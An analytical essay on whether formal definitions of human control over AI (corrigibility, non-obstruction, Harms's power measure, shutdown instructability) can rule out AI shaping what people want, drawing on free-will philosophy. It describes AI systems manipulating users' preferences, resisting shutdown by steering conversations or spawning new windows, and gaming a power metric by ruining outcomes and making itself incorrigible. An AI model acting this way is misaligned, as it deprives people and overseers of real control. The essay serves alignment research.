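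Owners who train an AI system to win people over may also get harmful behaviour they didn't ask for. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. The models were told to stay truthful, but misleading or otherwise harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons. It usually remained uncommon, and disinformation fell in one model's social media posts. When real people compared one model's product descriptions from before and after training, they preferred the later version 56 per cent of the time. The share of that model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent after training.

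An AI system can change what people want even when its score doesn't reward the change and its owner doesn't seek it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. An assistant that asks a resident which of two dams she prefers might therefore make her keener on having a dam. Krueger and colleagues observe that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them incidentally. They often prefer such a system to one with an incentive to keep preferences fixed, which would also discourage changes that come from good arguments.

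These differences affect who is to blame. An owner who tells an adviser to promote the reservoir is responsible in the same way as a hidden lobbyist. A company that trains its adviser on thumbs-up ratings seems careless rather than scheming, since it chose that score and researchers have published warnings about such scores for years. If the adviser favours dams only because its training text discussed them more, nobody may be to blame until someone notices the bias and doesn't try to correct it.

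The cause may matter much less for the residents' control, since the same answers would lead to the same vote. But it does affect whether somebody else has gained the control they lost. A lobbying owner has gained it. Nobody has taken it in the other two cases. The result depends on which side's supporters give more ratings in the case of the thumbs-up adviser, and on what was in some old text in the case of the accidental tilt.

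The cause also affects how easily people could regain control. If a system shifts people's wants by accident, developers can try to correct it once someone notices, and no score rewards the system for doing it again. If an owner is responsible, people can sue or regulate the owner, or vote to end its contract. But if the score itself rewards shaping people's wants, a system blocked from using one method is still rewarded for finding another, as when the booking assistant stopped lying to its customers and began talking them out of the trip.

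## Can a formal definition of control exclude shaped wants?

If blocking one way of shaping people's wants only rewards an AI system for finding another, developers might do better to define human control and train systems to preserve it. The definition would have to be exact enough to compute, and would have to give a bad score to a town whose adviser had decided what its residents wanted. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed several definitions.

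Much of this work starts from *corrigibility*, an AI system's openness to correction by people. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues. Under that definition, a corrigible system at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It tends to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and any new AI systems it creates must also be corrigible. It also "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers". A system can be corrigible without being good. The alignment researcher Alex Turner imagines an AI that hurts one random person a day but never resists being switched off, and he counts it as corrigible.

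Recent definitions are precise about updates and off switches. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goal. A town adviser with such a goal would let the council retrain it, but the council may see no reason to, since the residents are pleased with their dam. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five objectives in strict order: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task itself. Truthfulness would stop an adviser from inventing a hostile regulator, but on its own it wouldn't stop the adviser from choosing which true things to mention.

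### Keeping every goal within reach

In 2020 Turner proposed a condition called *non-obstruction*, which he thinks explains why people want corrigible systems in the first place. We don't know exactly what our goals are, so we want an AI that won't get in the way of whichever goal we turn out to have. Let *S* be a wide set of goals that people might have, and *P* any one of them. *V*ₚ(on) is how well people can expect to do by the standard of *P* if they switch the AI on and pursue *P* as they realistically would, mistakes included. *V*ₚ(off) is the same with the AI off. The AI is non-obstructive if

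*V*ₚ(on) ≥ *V*ₚ(off) for every *P* in *S*.

In words, switching it on must not lower what people could attain for any goal in the set.

Turner illustrates this with a tiny game. With the AI off, a player can choose between doughnuts and dogs. If she switches it on, the AI chooses for her, and it can also provide pancakes, which she can't get alone. An AI that always picks pancakes helps her if she wants pancakes, but obstructs her if she prefers dogs. One that always picks dogs obstructs her if she prefers doughnuts. To avoid obstructing anyone, an AI has to let the result depend on what the person wants, for instance by leaving the choice to her.

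To apply the condition to the town, suppose it would get whatever it first leaned towards 90 per cent of the time without an adviser. An adviser that aims at the reservoir raises this to 97 per cent if the town first leaned towards the reservoir, and lowers it to 7 per cent if the town first leaned towards the wetland. The adviser therefore obstructs the wetland goal and fails the condition. This is a better result than the counterfactual account gave, because Turner's formula assigns people a goal before the AI has done anything. If we instead took *P* to be what the residents want on polling day, a town that wanted the wetland would vote for it and get it, and the adviser would pass.

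Turner's test for manipulation works in the same way. Suppose you ask an AI to help you choose shoes, and you would end up buying blue ones whatever shoes you had first preferred. Turner thinks the AI is then probably manipulating you, because a non-manipulative AI would let your actions depend on your preferences. By this test the adviser is manipulating the town, which nearly always ends up with the reservoir.

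The hydrologist is a harder case. After she explains that the rock leaks, the residents choose the wetland whatever they first preferred, so she seems to count as a manipulator under the shoe test. Turner can reply that goals concern final outcomes. The residents wanted the reservoir for cheap water. If the money saved on a leaking dam can pay for a pipeline, her advice makes cheap water easier to get and obstructs nothing they ultimately care about.

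That reply seems right, but it makes a deeper goal the starting point, and that goal must then stay fixed. The adviser could get the residents to care less about their bills and more about herons, or the reverse. We could judge that change only by a still deeper goal, and there may not be one. Many residents presumably care about both and have never decided how much of one they would give up for the other. The readers who let a chatbot choose their book had even less of a preference to begin with. A test of whether someone would have bought blue shoes whatever she first preferred has nothing to vary if she had no particular preference at first.

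The requirement to protect every goal is also very strict. Suppose an adviser tells an undecided town about a slightly smaller dam with a marsh beside it. The adviser fails if knowing about the marsh makes things even a little worse in the case where the town comes to want only water, however much it would help if the town came to want herons. When a critic raised this kind of problem, Turner suggested allowing a small loss. The AI might, for example, have to preserve 98 per cent of what people could attain for each goal.

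Turner offered non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what people want from corrigible systems, not as something to train an AI on. He acknowledged that real people don't have a single function that scores every outcome. He also suspected that "unwanted manipulation" might be the wrong thing to try to define.

### Drawing people's values at random

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) argues that an AI's overriding objective should be to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. An AI can't maximise people's power without some way to measure it, and Max Harms had already proposed a measure that doesn't depend on knowing what anyone actually wants.

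The measure draws two sets of values, *v* and *v′*, independently from a fixed distribution *Q*. It then compares two imagined outcomes, and scores both by *v*:

power = E[*v*(*d*)] − E[*v*(*d′*)].

E is the average over all the draws. In the first outcome, *d*, the person acts as someone with values *v* would, but her actual values are *v′*, and anything her face or diary might reveal reflects *v′* as well. In the second, *d′*, she has values *v′* and acts on them. The difference is how much better the outcome is, by the standard of *v*, when her actions express *v* than when they express other values.

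Harms explains the first outcome with the example of a queen, Alice, who likes pizza (+80) more than cake (+10) and hates broccoli (−50). She orders pizza 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. If her servants bring what she orders, her power over her dinner is about 57. If they get three orders in ten wrong, it drops to 31. If they ignore her orders and bring pizza every night because her body language shows it is her favourite, it drops to zero.

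Harms measures control through action. On this measure, Sen's unconscious patient, whose doctors did what he would have chosen, would have no power, and neither would Ann, whose officials anticipate her wishes. Sen and Nagel understand control differently, but the stricter view has some merit for AI, because a system that acts on its own reading of people's minds might not stop when they tell it to.

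Harms fixed *Q*, the distribution of values that the measure draws from, in advance and gave more weight to simpler values. He saw that if the measure used people's actual values instead, an AI could raise its score by changing which values people were likely to have. The AI would usually gain by making those values more random, since a person's choices appear to matter more when she might have wanted almost anything. Because *Q* is fixed, changing people's actual values doesn't affect it.

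For the town, let *Q* give reservoir and wetland an equal chance, and let an outcome score 1 if it matches the values drawn and 0 if it doesn't. When residents vote according to *v*, they get what *v* favours, so the first average is 1. When they vote according to the unrelated *v′*, they get what *v* favours half the time, so the second average is 0.5. The town's power is therefore 0.5, the highest it could be under an honest council. If the council ignored the vote, the town's power would be zero.

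The town's power is 0.5 whether its adviser is neutral, aims at the reservoir or aims at the wetland. This is because Harms places influences such as brainwashing before values in his causal diagram, and the measure replaces whatever values they produced with a random draw. We could instead treat the town's first leaning as its values and the adviser as something that interferes between those values and the vote. An adviser that aims at the reservoir would then leave the town with a power of only 0.02. The formula does not specify whether to use the first leaning or what the town wants after the adviser has influenced it.

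Harms knew that the measure gave an AI no reason not to brainwash people, and added a separate penalty for changing their values.

### A high score for ruining everything

In 2025, while working through a toy problem, Harms found a much worse fault in the second half of the formula. The minus sign lets an AI raise the score by making *d′* terrible.

At first this doesn't look easy to exploit. The AI doesn't know which *v* will do the scoring, and Harms had assumed that any attempt to make the second outcome worse would probably damage the first as well. But there is a way to tell the two apart. In the second outcome, the person's actions always match her values. In the first they match only by chance, because the measure drew the two separately. An AI that can read both could therefore follow this policy:

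- If what people do fails to match what they value, obey them.
- If it matches, make the outcome as bad as possible.

Suppose the AI that builds the town's projects can also poison the valley, an outcome everyone would score at −10 whatever else they valued. The table compares a builder that always obeys the vote with one that follows the perverse policy.

| The two draws | Obedient builder | Perverse builder |
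|---|---|---|
| Same values (half the time) | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Different values (half the time) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average, which is the town's "power" | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The ruined outcomes in the top row don't lower the perverse builder's score, because they appear on both sides of the minus sign and cancel. By the formula, this builder gives the town eleven times as much power as the obedient one does. But real residents who want a wetland generally vote for one, and when votes match values, the perverse builder poisons the valley. Harms adds that an easy way for a real AI to ruin things would be to make itself incorrigible first.

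He considered two patches. The first drops the second average, so that the AI maximises E[*v*(*d*)]. This works in the town, where the obedient builder now scores 1 and the perverse one −4.5. But when people's instructions are ambiguous, such an AI would tend to serve the values most typical in *Q*. If most of those values would benefit from an AI with more resources, it might gather power for itself until somebody cleared up the ambiguity.

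The other patch draws a third set of values, *v\**. In the second outcome the person still acts on *v′*, but her actual values are now *v\**, so actions and values match only by chance on both sides. The AI can no longer tell from a match which outcome it is in. In the town, the obedient builder again outscores the perverse one, 0.5 to 0.25. Harms still disliked this version because it is even more complicated, keeps the minus sign and doesn't seem to express what power is.

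He concluded that the formula should be discarded, except as a warning. He still thinks corrigibility is the most promising goal, but his main advice is not to trust his mathematics. He had warned from the start that the formula was surely wrong somewhere, yet none of the researchers who read it seem to have noticed this fault. The formula looked sensible and gave the right answers about Queen Alice, which should worry anyone who hopes to settle the matter with a better equation.

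Neither patch would have helped with shaped wants. Both versions still replace the residents' wants with random draws, so the adviser can keep changing the real wants without affecting the score.

### Being able to switch it off

Carey and Everitt focus on a single instruction, the one to shut down. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might steer the conversation so that a user never asks it to stop, or open a new window when she does.

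In their notation, *H* = 0 means that the human asks for a shutdown, *S* = 0 means that the system and anything it has created shut down, and *U* is how good the result is for her. Zero is the lowest acceptable level of *U*. A system is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If we set the request by hand, as we did with the town's wants, the system certainly shuts down.
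- **Vigilance:** if E[*U* | what she can observe] < E[*U* with shutdown | what she can observe], then *H* = 0. The human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, letting the system continue would be worse for her. The system must ensure that this always holds.
- **Caution:** E[*U* with shutdown] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down must be acceptable at any rate, so that it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

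Carey and Everitt prove that such a system never leaves people below the acceptable level on average. When continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks for a shutdown and an obedient system complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The human therefore does at least as well as if the system had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would be acceptable on average.

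They also suggest a simple test of whether people are in control, which is whether the AI would still obey if those people changed their minds. They turn this into a version of Turner's non-obstruction, which changes the human's values and behavior and checks that she still does at least as well as she would with a shutdown. Their result about autonomy proves that a system passes for every such change that leaves her vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. This result doesn't require caution.

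The theorem distinguishes control from good service. Suppose the chatbot manipulates a user into asking for the wrong thing, works out what she really values, and then does the opposite of what she asked. It shuts down exactly when it should, but if she came to value simply being obeyed, it would fail her every time, with an expected *U* of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. An AI can therefore shut down at the right times and still obstruct people in a way that a shutdown-instructable AI can't.

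In the town, a shutdown would mean dismissing the adviser. Suppose the adviser is obedient and the town can easily do without it, so whether it meets the definition depends only on the residents' vigilance. Suppose also that the residents leaned towards the wetland, and the adviser has talked them into loving the dam. If *U* represents their original wants, they ought to dismiss the adviser. They don't, because they are delighted with it, so they aren't vigilant and the adviser fails the definition. If *U* represents their current wants, the adviser is serving them well, so they have no reason to dismiss it and it meets the definition.

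Even the stricter reading does not exclude all shaped wants. Suppose that, judged by their original wants, the residents lose 2 from losing the wetland but gain 3 from the adviser's help with roads and schools. Keeping the adviser is worth 1 and dismissing it is worth 0, so a vigilant town keeps it, and its advice about the valley stays biased. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their conditions rule out threats, deception and withheld information as ways to avoid a shutdown, but still allow the system to influence people's moods, their preferences and their instructions about other things if it does enough good to compensate. Their example is an AI that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

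Removing a system's incentive to manipulate people doesn't ensure that their judgement stays sound. One method, *causal indifference*, trains a system to plan as though its behaviour couldn't affect whether people ask it to shut down. The system then has no incentive to influence the request, but it also has none to keep people properly informed. It can still manipulate people for some unrelated benefit and impair their judgement about the shutdown as a side effect.

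The larger difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt observe that anyone who could write that down could build an AI to maximise it directly and would have much less need for instructions. They hope that approximations will do, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or having a system explain its consequences in detail. Residents would judge an adviser better after hearing a rival question it. But these methods help people apply their standards, so they are less useful when the adviser has changed those standards.

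### Which want goes into the formula?

The three definitions use different sources for what people want, and under each one, whether the town counts as having control depends on which want we use. In the table, we assume an adviser that aims for the reservoir.

| Definition | Where the wants come from | Using wants on polling day | Using first leanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-obstruction | Fixed before the AI acts | Passes | Fails |
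| Harms's power | Drawn at random from *Q* | 0.5, the same as with no adviser | 0.02 |
| Shutdown instructability | Assumed to be the person's true utility, which she judges soundly | Passes | Fails, unless the adviser does enough good elsewhere |

Testing first leanings, as in the last column, is not a full solution because it still counts good advice as a loss of control. If the hydrologist were as persuasive as the adviser, the residents' power, measured from their first leanings, would again be 0.02. Turner's appeal to deeper goals can avoid counting her advice as a loss of control, but somebody must say which goals are deep enough to count and guarantee that the AI doesn't change them.

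A definition that fixes the goal doesn't cover people who form one during the conversation. One that draws the goal at random doesn't account for people's actual history, so a town that argued about its valley for ten years scores the same as one that asked a chatbot last week. One that assumes sound judgement excludes the possibility that an adviser has damaged it in a way that nobody, including the residents, can see. All three omit how people came to want what they want, and which ways of coming to want it are acceptable. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, claims that no definition of this kind exists.

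Developers could still use these formulas for narrower purposes. A council that ignores the vote scores zero for power, and an adviser that resists dismissal or makes itself indispensable isn't shutdown instructable. A system that avoided these serious failures would leave the residents able to act if they changed their minds. But somebody has to decide which of the residents' wants are really theirs before a developer can use any of the three formulas to protect what they want.

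## Does control require wants formed independently of AI?

The simplest way to identify the residents' own wants would be to count only those they formed without any influence from AI. Such wants would have *independence*, and on some views, acting on a want counts as control only if the want is independent. Some people define independence by comparing a want with what the person would otherwise have wanted, and others by looking at how she came to hold it. A more basic question is whether control requires independence at all. Economists argued over a version of this question, about advertising, long before chatbots existed.

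### When suppliers create the wants they satisfy

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) attacked the assumption that a rich country should keep producing more because people want more. He argued that a person's wants are urgent only if they are "original with himself" and, above all, are not created by the process that satisfies them. Producers create wants actively, by advertising, and passively, because people want what they see their neighbours enjoying. More production may then leave people no better off, since it satisfies wants that production itself created.

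Galbraith objected only to wants created by the process that satisfies them. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, and thought we would have every reason to applaud efforts to supply the shirts. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and feeding them made them work harder, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. In another of Galbraith's examples, a humanitarian begs passers-by for money for hospital beds but refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full.

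Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, replied that hardly any wants are original in this sense. The innate ones are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and we learn the rest from other people. Nobody wanted novels before they existed. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to help. Hayek argued that if a want mattered less because it came from outside, all of human culture would matter less too.

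Hayek's argument seems decisive against the general claim that outside origin discredits a want. He also meant it to defeat the narrower complaint that whoever satisfies the want also created it, since producing literature creates the demand for it. Galbraith's example of the town doctor helps Hayek here more than Galbraith seems to have noticed, because a pedestrian with a broken leg urgently needs a bed even if the man offering it broke the leg.

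Hayek answers only part of the complaint. He shows that a want can be worth satisfying even if its supplier created it, but not that satisfying it justifies having created it. The number of patients a doctor treats is a good reason to admire him if they were hurt on icy roads, but not if he ran them over, even though they need treatment just as much. Similarly, a teacher can't defend poetry lessons just by observing that her pupils now want poems. She has to say what reading poems does for them, and often she can.

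This is why the residents' delight with their dam is poor evidence in a case of self-ratifying control. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) raises the same worry about advanced AI in general, which could become very good at satisfying wants that it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow".

But that point is about evidence, not control. Suppose one company runs the adviser and another, which never speaks to the residents, builds whatever they vote for. Separate companies now create and satisfy the residents' wants, but the adviser's aim still settles the vote, and the residents' first leaning still hardly matters. Merging the companies would give the adviser a motive, but it would not reduce the town's control any further. The man with the demons also shows that evidence and control are separate questions. Galbraith thought the man's wants were worth serving, yet the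 man has no say in what he will want tomorrow.

### Waking up with somebody else's values

Philosophers who write about free will have studied such demons closely. They usually ask whether a person is morally responsible for an act, but their arguments bear on control because responsibility seems to require it. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys the best-known examples.

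In a thought experiment by Alfred Mele, Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people, but leaves her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, so she thinks it over, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon.

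Sally passes the counterfactual test, because George would have lived if she had wanted to spare him. Mele nevertheless judges that she isn't responsible. Cyr reports in *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* that most participants in experiments with similar stories seem to agree. Mele bases his judgment on Sally's past. As a teenager she was petty and somewhat cruel, and she worked hard to become kind. She was largely responsible for a character that ruled out killing George, and the psychologists removed it overnight.

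Derk Pereboom's argument uses four stories about Professor Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons:

- Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes his reasoning so selfish that he is certain to decide to kill.
- The scientists program him in advance to reason and act as they intend.
- He grows up in a selfish society that teaches him to reason in the same way.
- Nobody manipulates him, but he lives in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and he comes to reason in the same way.

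In every story, Plum responds to reasons and approves of the desire he acts on, which many philosophers think is enough for responsibility. Yet he hardly seems responsible when the scientists press the button. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring stories differ in a way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary deterministic world either. Demetriou's *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* describes the first stage of the argument as an attempt to show that someone can meet those conditions and still lack the control that responsibility requires.

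Pereboom's button example is the strongest case for requiring wants formed independently of AI. If an AI system changed people's values that way, it would be very odd to say they remained in control because they still did what they wanted. But Pereboom's sequence of cases also connects the button to an ordinary upbringing, so anyone who accepts every step must also conclude that people raised in the ordinary way lack control, which goes too far.

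### If every influence counts, nobody has control

If a wish is a person's own only when nothing outside her produced it, then only a person who had created herself could have wishes of her own. A resident who wants a reservoir may say that she weighed the adviser's case by her own values, but those values came from her parents, her school and a drought when she was nine. If she judged those influences at all, she did so with earlier dispositions, which came from her genes and her first years.

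Mickelson considers this conclusion in discussing another of Mele's stories, in which a goddess called Diana creates an embryo so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Perhaps Ernie lacks free will because he didn't create himself, and determinism is irrelevant. If so, nobody can have free will, since nobody creates themselves.

Whatever the truth about free will, control over outcomes can't require this. By that standard nobody has ever had any control, so AI couldn't take it away, and a town whose council honours votes would have no more control than a town whose council burns them. Pereboom's own conclusion is narrower. His *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* is about "basic desert" responsibility, meaning whether people deserve blame simply for what they have done. Someone could decide that nobody deserves blame in that sense and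 still want the council to count the votes.

Harry Frankfurt avoids the regress by holding that how freely a person acts doesn't depend on the origin of the conditions that lead him to choose. On that view, Sally is responsible, and control doesn't require independently formed wants. Michael McKenna makes this easier to accept by taking Pereboom's stories in reverse order, starting with the ordinary deterministic world. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible there, so she should suspend judgement. If neighbouring stories don't differ in any relevant way, she should then suspend judgement about the button too. In support, McKenna cites real people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts report. Few of us would say that a new mother has lost control of her life because her baby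 changed what she cares about.

Other philosophers accept that Sally and the first Plum aren't responsible, and look for what separates them from the rest of us. One obvious difference is that somebody manipulated them on purpose. De Marco and Cyr challenge this explanation with the case of Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally was until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house and changes her in the same way. If Natalie isn't responsible for the killing that follows, the absence of a manipulator makes no difference. In that case, it would also make no difference whether an adviser tilted a town's wants by accident or on purpose.

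McKenna has also suggested a compromise, in which manipulated people are fully responsible for what they do afterwards but are responsible for fewer things than the rest of us, because they aren't responsible for the character they act from. This fits the town well, since the residents control what happens to the valley, given what they want, but have very little control over what they want. Chin and colleagues similarly distinguish being in control of a particular goal from being in control generally.

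Control over outcomes alone is not enough, because humanity could "stay in control" while whoever set the advisers' aims got whatever they liked. But people can have some control over their wants without having created themselves. This control comes in degrees, and a town whose first leaning makes a difference of 0.90 has far more of it than one whose first leaning makes a difference of 0.04.

### Byrnes's doubt about the whole idea

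The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the problem is more basic. His *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) starts from people's ordinary picture of the will as a source of action with no causes of its own. On this picture, the more completely we can explain why somebody did something, the less free the act seems. Even learning that a hormone from an empty stomach makes him want food can leave Byrnes feeling a little "puppeteered".

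Byrnes thinks our everyday idea of manipulation depends on treating a person's will as the place where actions begin. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and stop there. But people's deepest desires depend on their biology and surroundings, and an observer who understood these well enough could predict how any influence would change those desires. The better someone can model a person, Byrnes argues, the less sense it makes to ask whether that person is expressing her own agency. A very capable AI might come to see people much as someone balancing a pile of rocks sees the rocks, without that question arising.

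Such an AI might sincerely want to avoid manipulating anyone and still do it. People tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't, which is why the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People* uses "influence" rather than "manipulate". An AI could gradually shift a society's norms towards some goal of its own while classing every step as helpful advice. Byrnes grants that false intuitions are often harmless. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but he could still plan flights to it at NASA by ignoring that intuition. He fears that a capable AI would likewise ignore the intuitive idea of manipulation and plan using an accurate model of people that had no place for it.

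A person can control an outcome even when others can predict what she will want. A waiter who has served Ann for twenty years knows that she will order the soup, but her order still decides what she eats. If she had been in the mood for fish, he would probably have guessed that too. The argument does not refute the counterfactual account, which never required wants to be uncaused. It does weaken the extra condition that many people would like to add to that account, if the condition means that wants must begin with the person.

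Prediction does matter when somebody uses it to choose what to do to a person. Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, asks why Diana isn't nervous. If she had given Ernie free will, she ought to worry that he won't use it as she would like, and Todd takes her calm as a sign that he isn't free. Ann's waiter is calm too, but he just lets Ann order, whereas Diana made the embryo so that Ernie would do what she wanted. An AI system that predicts how you would react to each possible answer, and picks one to produce a particular reaction, is much more like Diana.

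One could therefore try to build AI that informs people without aiming at what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this matches our intuitions well, but he rejects it. He hopes that advanced AI will discover important, unfamiliar truths and explain them, and he doubts that anything could explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understood it. A reader of his post suggested a compromise, in which the AI tries to make people understand the evidence and arguments but doesn't aim at the conclusion they draw, as a good hydrologist would. This would be much better than an adviser that aims to get a dam built, although the AI would still choose which arguments to explain.

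### Can people draw the line anyway?

Another reader objected that control doesn't need an uncaused will, because engineers already define it mechanically. A system controls something if it keeps pushing an error towards zero, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. Byrnes answered that a muddled everyday concept can exist alongside a precise one that captures part of it. But the engineering definition doesn't distinguish counsel from manipulation. A thermostat controls the temperature no matter who set it. Similarly, Byrnes points out that if an AI brainwashed a man into wanting paperclips above all else, he could still pursue them with clever plans, and by at least one formal definition he would be as much an agent as before.

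The mechanical definition is more useful if we apply it to the adviser. Suppose a newspaper persuades some residents to favour the wetland, and the adviser's answers then change until those residents favour the dam again. Suppose the same happens after a public meeting and after the retired engineer's campaign. By this definition, the adviser controls what the town wants. We can say so without knowing which wants were originally the town's own or supposing that anyone's will is uncaused.

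In a further reply, a reader defined deception without mentioning free will. Under this definition, the deceiver tells someone falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on them in a way that serves the deceiver's preferences. Byrnes conceded that he had not shown that precise definitions are impossible. He meant that we shouldn't assume there is one for manipulation, the way we can for a sock. The reader's definition covers a lot of bad behaviour, but it takes the victim's preferences as given, so it doesn't cover an adviser that changes them by telling her true things.

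The most practical reply is to accept that there is no sharp line and let people draw a workable one. You would tell your AI not to influence you in any way you would consider manipulative, and to ask about doubtful cases. If the AI liked pink ponies, for example, it might report that it keeps describing futures in which ponies are wonderful, and you could let it continue or tell it to stop. Another reader thought this too hopeful, because a system that wanted ponies badly enough would look for effective ways to influence you that you wouldn't object to at the time, even if you would object to them now.

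People already make rough distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable influence in other areas. Courts don't need a theory of the uncaused self to decide whether a nephew put undue pressure on his dying aunt to change her will. But the nephew hasn't influenced the judge. Byrnes similarly says that people should judge an influence in advance, since a brainwashed person would be delighted to have been brainwashed. That is feasible for a single conversation but much harder for changes that take twenty years, because people would keep revising what counts as acceptable with judgement that the AI had already influenced.

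### How AI differs from parents, schools and advertisers

Requiring wants to be independent only of AI would avoid the regress, since people formed wants for thousands of years before AI existed. But the requirement would be arbitrary unless AI influences people in some way that parents, schools and advertisers don't. Being artificial isn't enough, because the residents would have no more control if a human adviser gave the town the same answers with the same effect.

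The most obvious difference between a mother's influence and an AI system's is reach, because a mother brings up a few children and one AI system can talk to millions of people. Reach doesn't change how much control each person has. A music service that narrowed only Tom's taste would harm him as much as one that narrowed everybody's. But reach does affect what people can do together and whether anyone is left who could point out to Tom that his taste has narrowed.

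The persuasion experiments suggest that personal knowledge matters less than people fear. Neither personal knowledge nor strength can be what makes an influence objectionable, because parents know their children far better than any assistant knows its users and are far more powerful than any adviser in the experiments. But a small child needs someone to bring her up and has no settled character to erase, whereas Sally had spent years building hers.

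Feedback is an important difference between AI and many older influences on what people want. An advertiser puts up a poster and waits for the sales figures, and a novelist never learns what most readers thought of the book. An AI system can adjust its next sentence to a user's last one, and its developer can train it on the approval of all its users. Parents also adjust constantly to their children, but most hope the child will eventually judge for herself, even if she then ignores them. A system that adjusts to keep someone wanting a particular thing can, in principle, cancel out everything else she hears, because it can respond whenever her wants begin to change.

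It also matters whether a single source shapes what people want. Hayek admitted that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought none could, because each competes with many others. Even a consumer who heard from only one producer would still have the example of other people, which Hayek considered a much stronger influence. He was writing about the markets of 1961, and his claims might not hold if those other people had all consulted the same AI assistant.

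Feedback and a single source both make it harder for people to lose a want once they have it, and that may matter more than where the want came from. Mele imagines a woman called Mabel who can immediately undo any change that manipulation makes to her mind. Cyr agrees that she would plausibly be responsible for what she does, whatever her history. Nobody has Mabel's power, but most people have a weak version of it. A girl whose parents have always wanted her to be a doctor can leave home at eighteen, meet people who think medicine is a dreadful life, and change her mind. But if an AI assistant has been encouraging her to be a doctor since she was ten, she will probably keep using it after she leaves home.

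## Can independence be measured against what people would otherwise have wanted?

Suppose the girl with the encouraging assistant still wants to be a doctor at twenty. If she would have wanted it anyway, the assistant seems to have made no difference, and her want is as independent as anybody's. This suggests comparing people's wants with what they would want in a *baseline*, an imagined situation without the AI's influence. This definition of independence doesn't require wants to be uncaused, because parents and teachers can still influence her in the baseline, but it does require someone to specify what the baseline is.

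### If the AI had done nothing

The simplest baseline is one in which the AI is inactive. A want is independent if the person would have been just as likely to have it with the AI doing nothing. Harms used this rule to repair his power measure, which gave an AI no reason not to brainwash people. He scored an AI's way of behaving, π, as

empowerment(π) × sim(*P*(*V* | π), *P*(*V* | π₀)).

Empowerment is how much the AI adds to people's power. *P*(*V* | π) is the probability of each set of values people might end up with if the AI follows policy π, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. The function sim measures how similar *P*(*V* | π) and *P*(*V* | π₀) are, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical. An AI that makes people powerful but transforms what they value therefore gets little credit.

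Suppose a town that first leaned towards the wetland has a 90 per cent chance of wanting it on polling day without an adviser, but only a 7 per cent chance with an adviser that aims for the reservoir. The two sets of probabilities overlap by 7 points on the wetland and 10 on the reservoir, which gives a simple similarity score of 0.17, so the adviser keeps only 17 per cent of any credit it has earned.

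The rule can also detect when an AI has kept wants from changing. Among towns that first leaned towards the reservoir, 10 per cent would change their minds without an adviser, but only 3 per cent do so with one. Surveying the advised towns before and after the advice would not reveal this effect, but comparing them with towns that had no adviser would show the difference of 7 percentage points.

The problem with the rule is that it counts every difference as damage. Harms admitted that it would discourage an AI from talking about the history of philosophy, even if people were glad the conversation had changed them. Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what people want. Harms replied that he meant to protect what people value for its own sake, not their plans, so an AI could still tell him that a shop was closed. On that reading, the hydrologist can report the leaking rock, because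 the residents will still want cheap water. But an AI guide couldn't take the residents to watch herons if some of them might come to love herons.

The rule also stops an AI from defending people, which seems worse. Suppose a developer is planning a campaign of false claims that would turn the town against the wetland if nobody answered them. With the AI inactive, the residents would end up wanting the reservoir. An AI that exposes the claims moves the residents away from that baseline and loses credit, even if they asked for its help. One of Harms's readers raised this objection, and Harms strengthened it. He said the AI couldn't even give people general tools for protecting themselves, and in the extreme it might manipulate them on behalf of whoever would otherwise have manipulated them. For example, if its work on the roads happened to keep the developer's campaigners out of town, it would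 gain credit by delivering their message itself.

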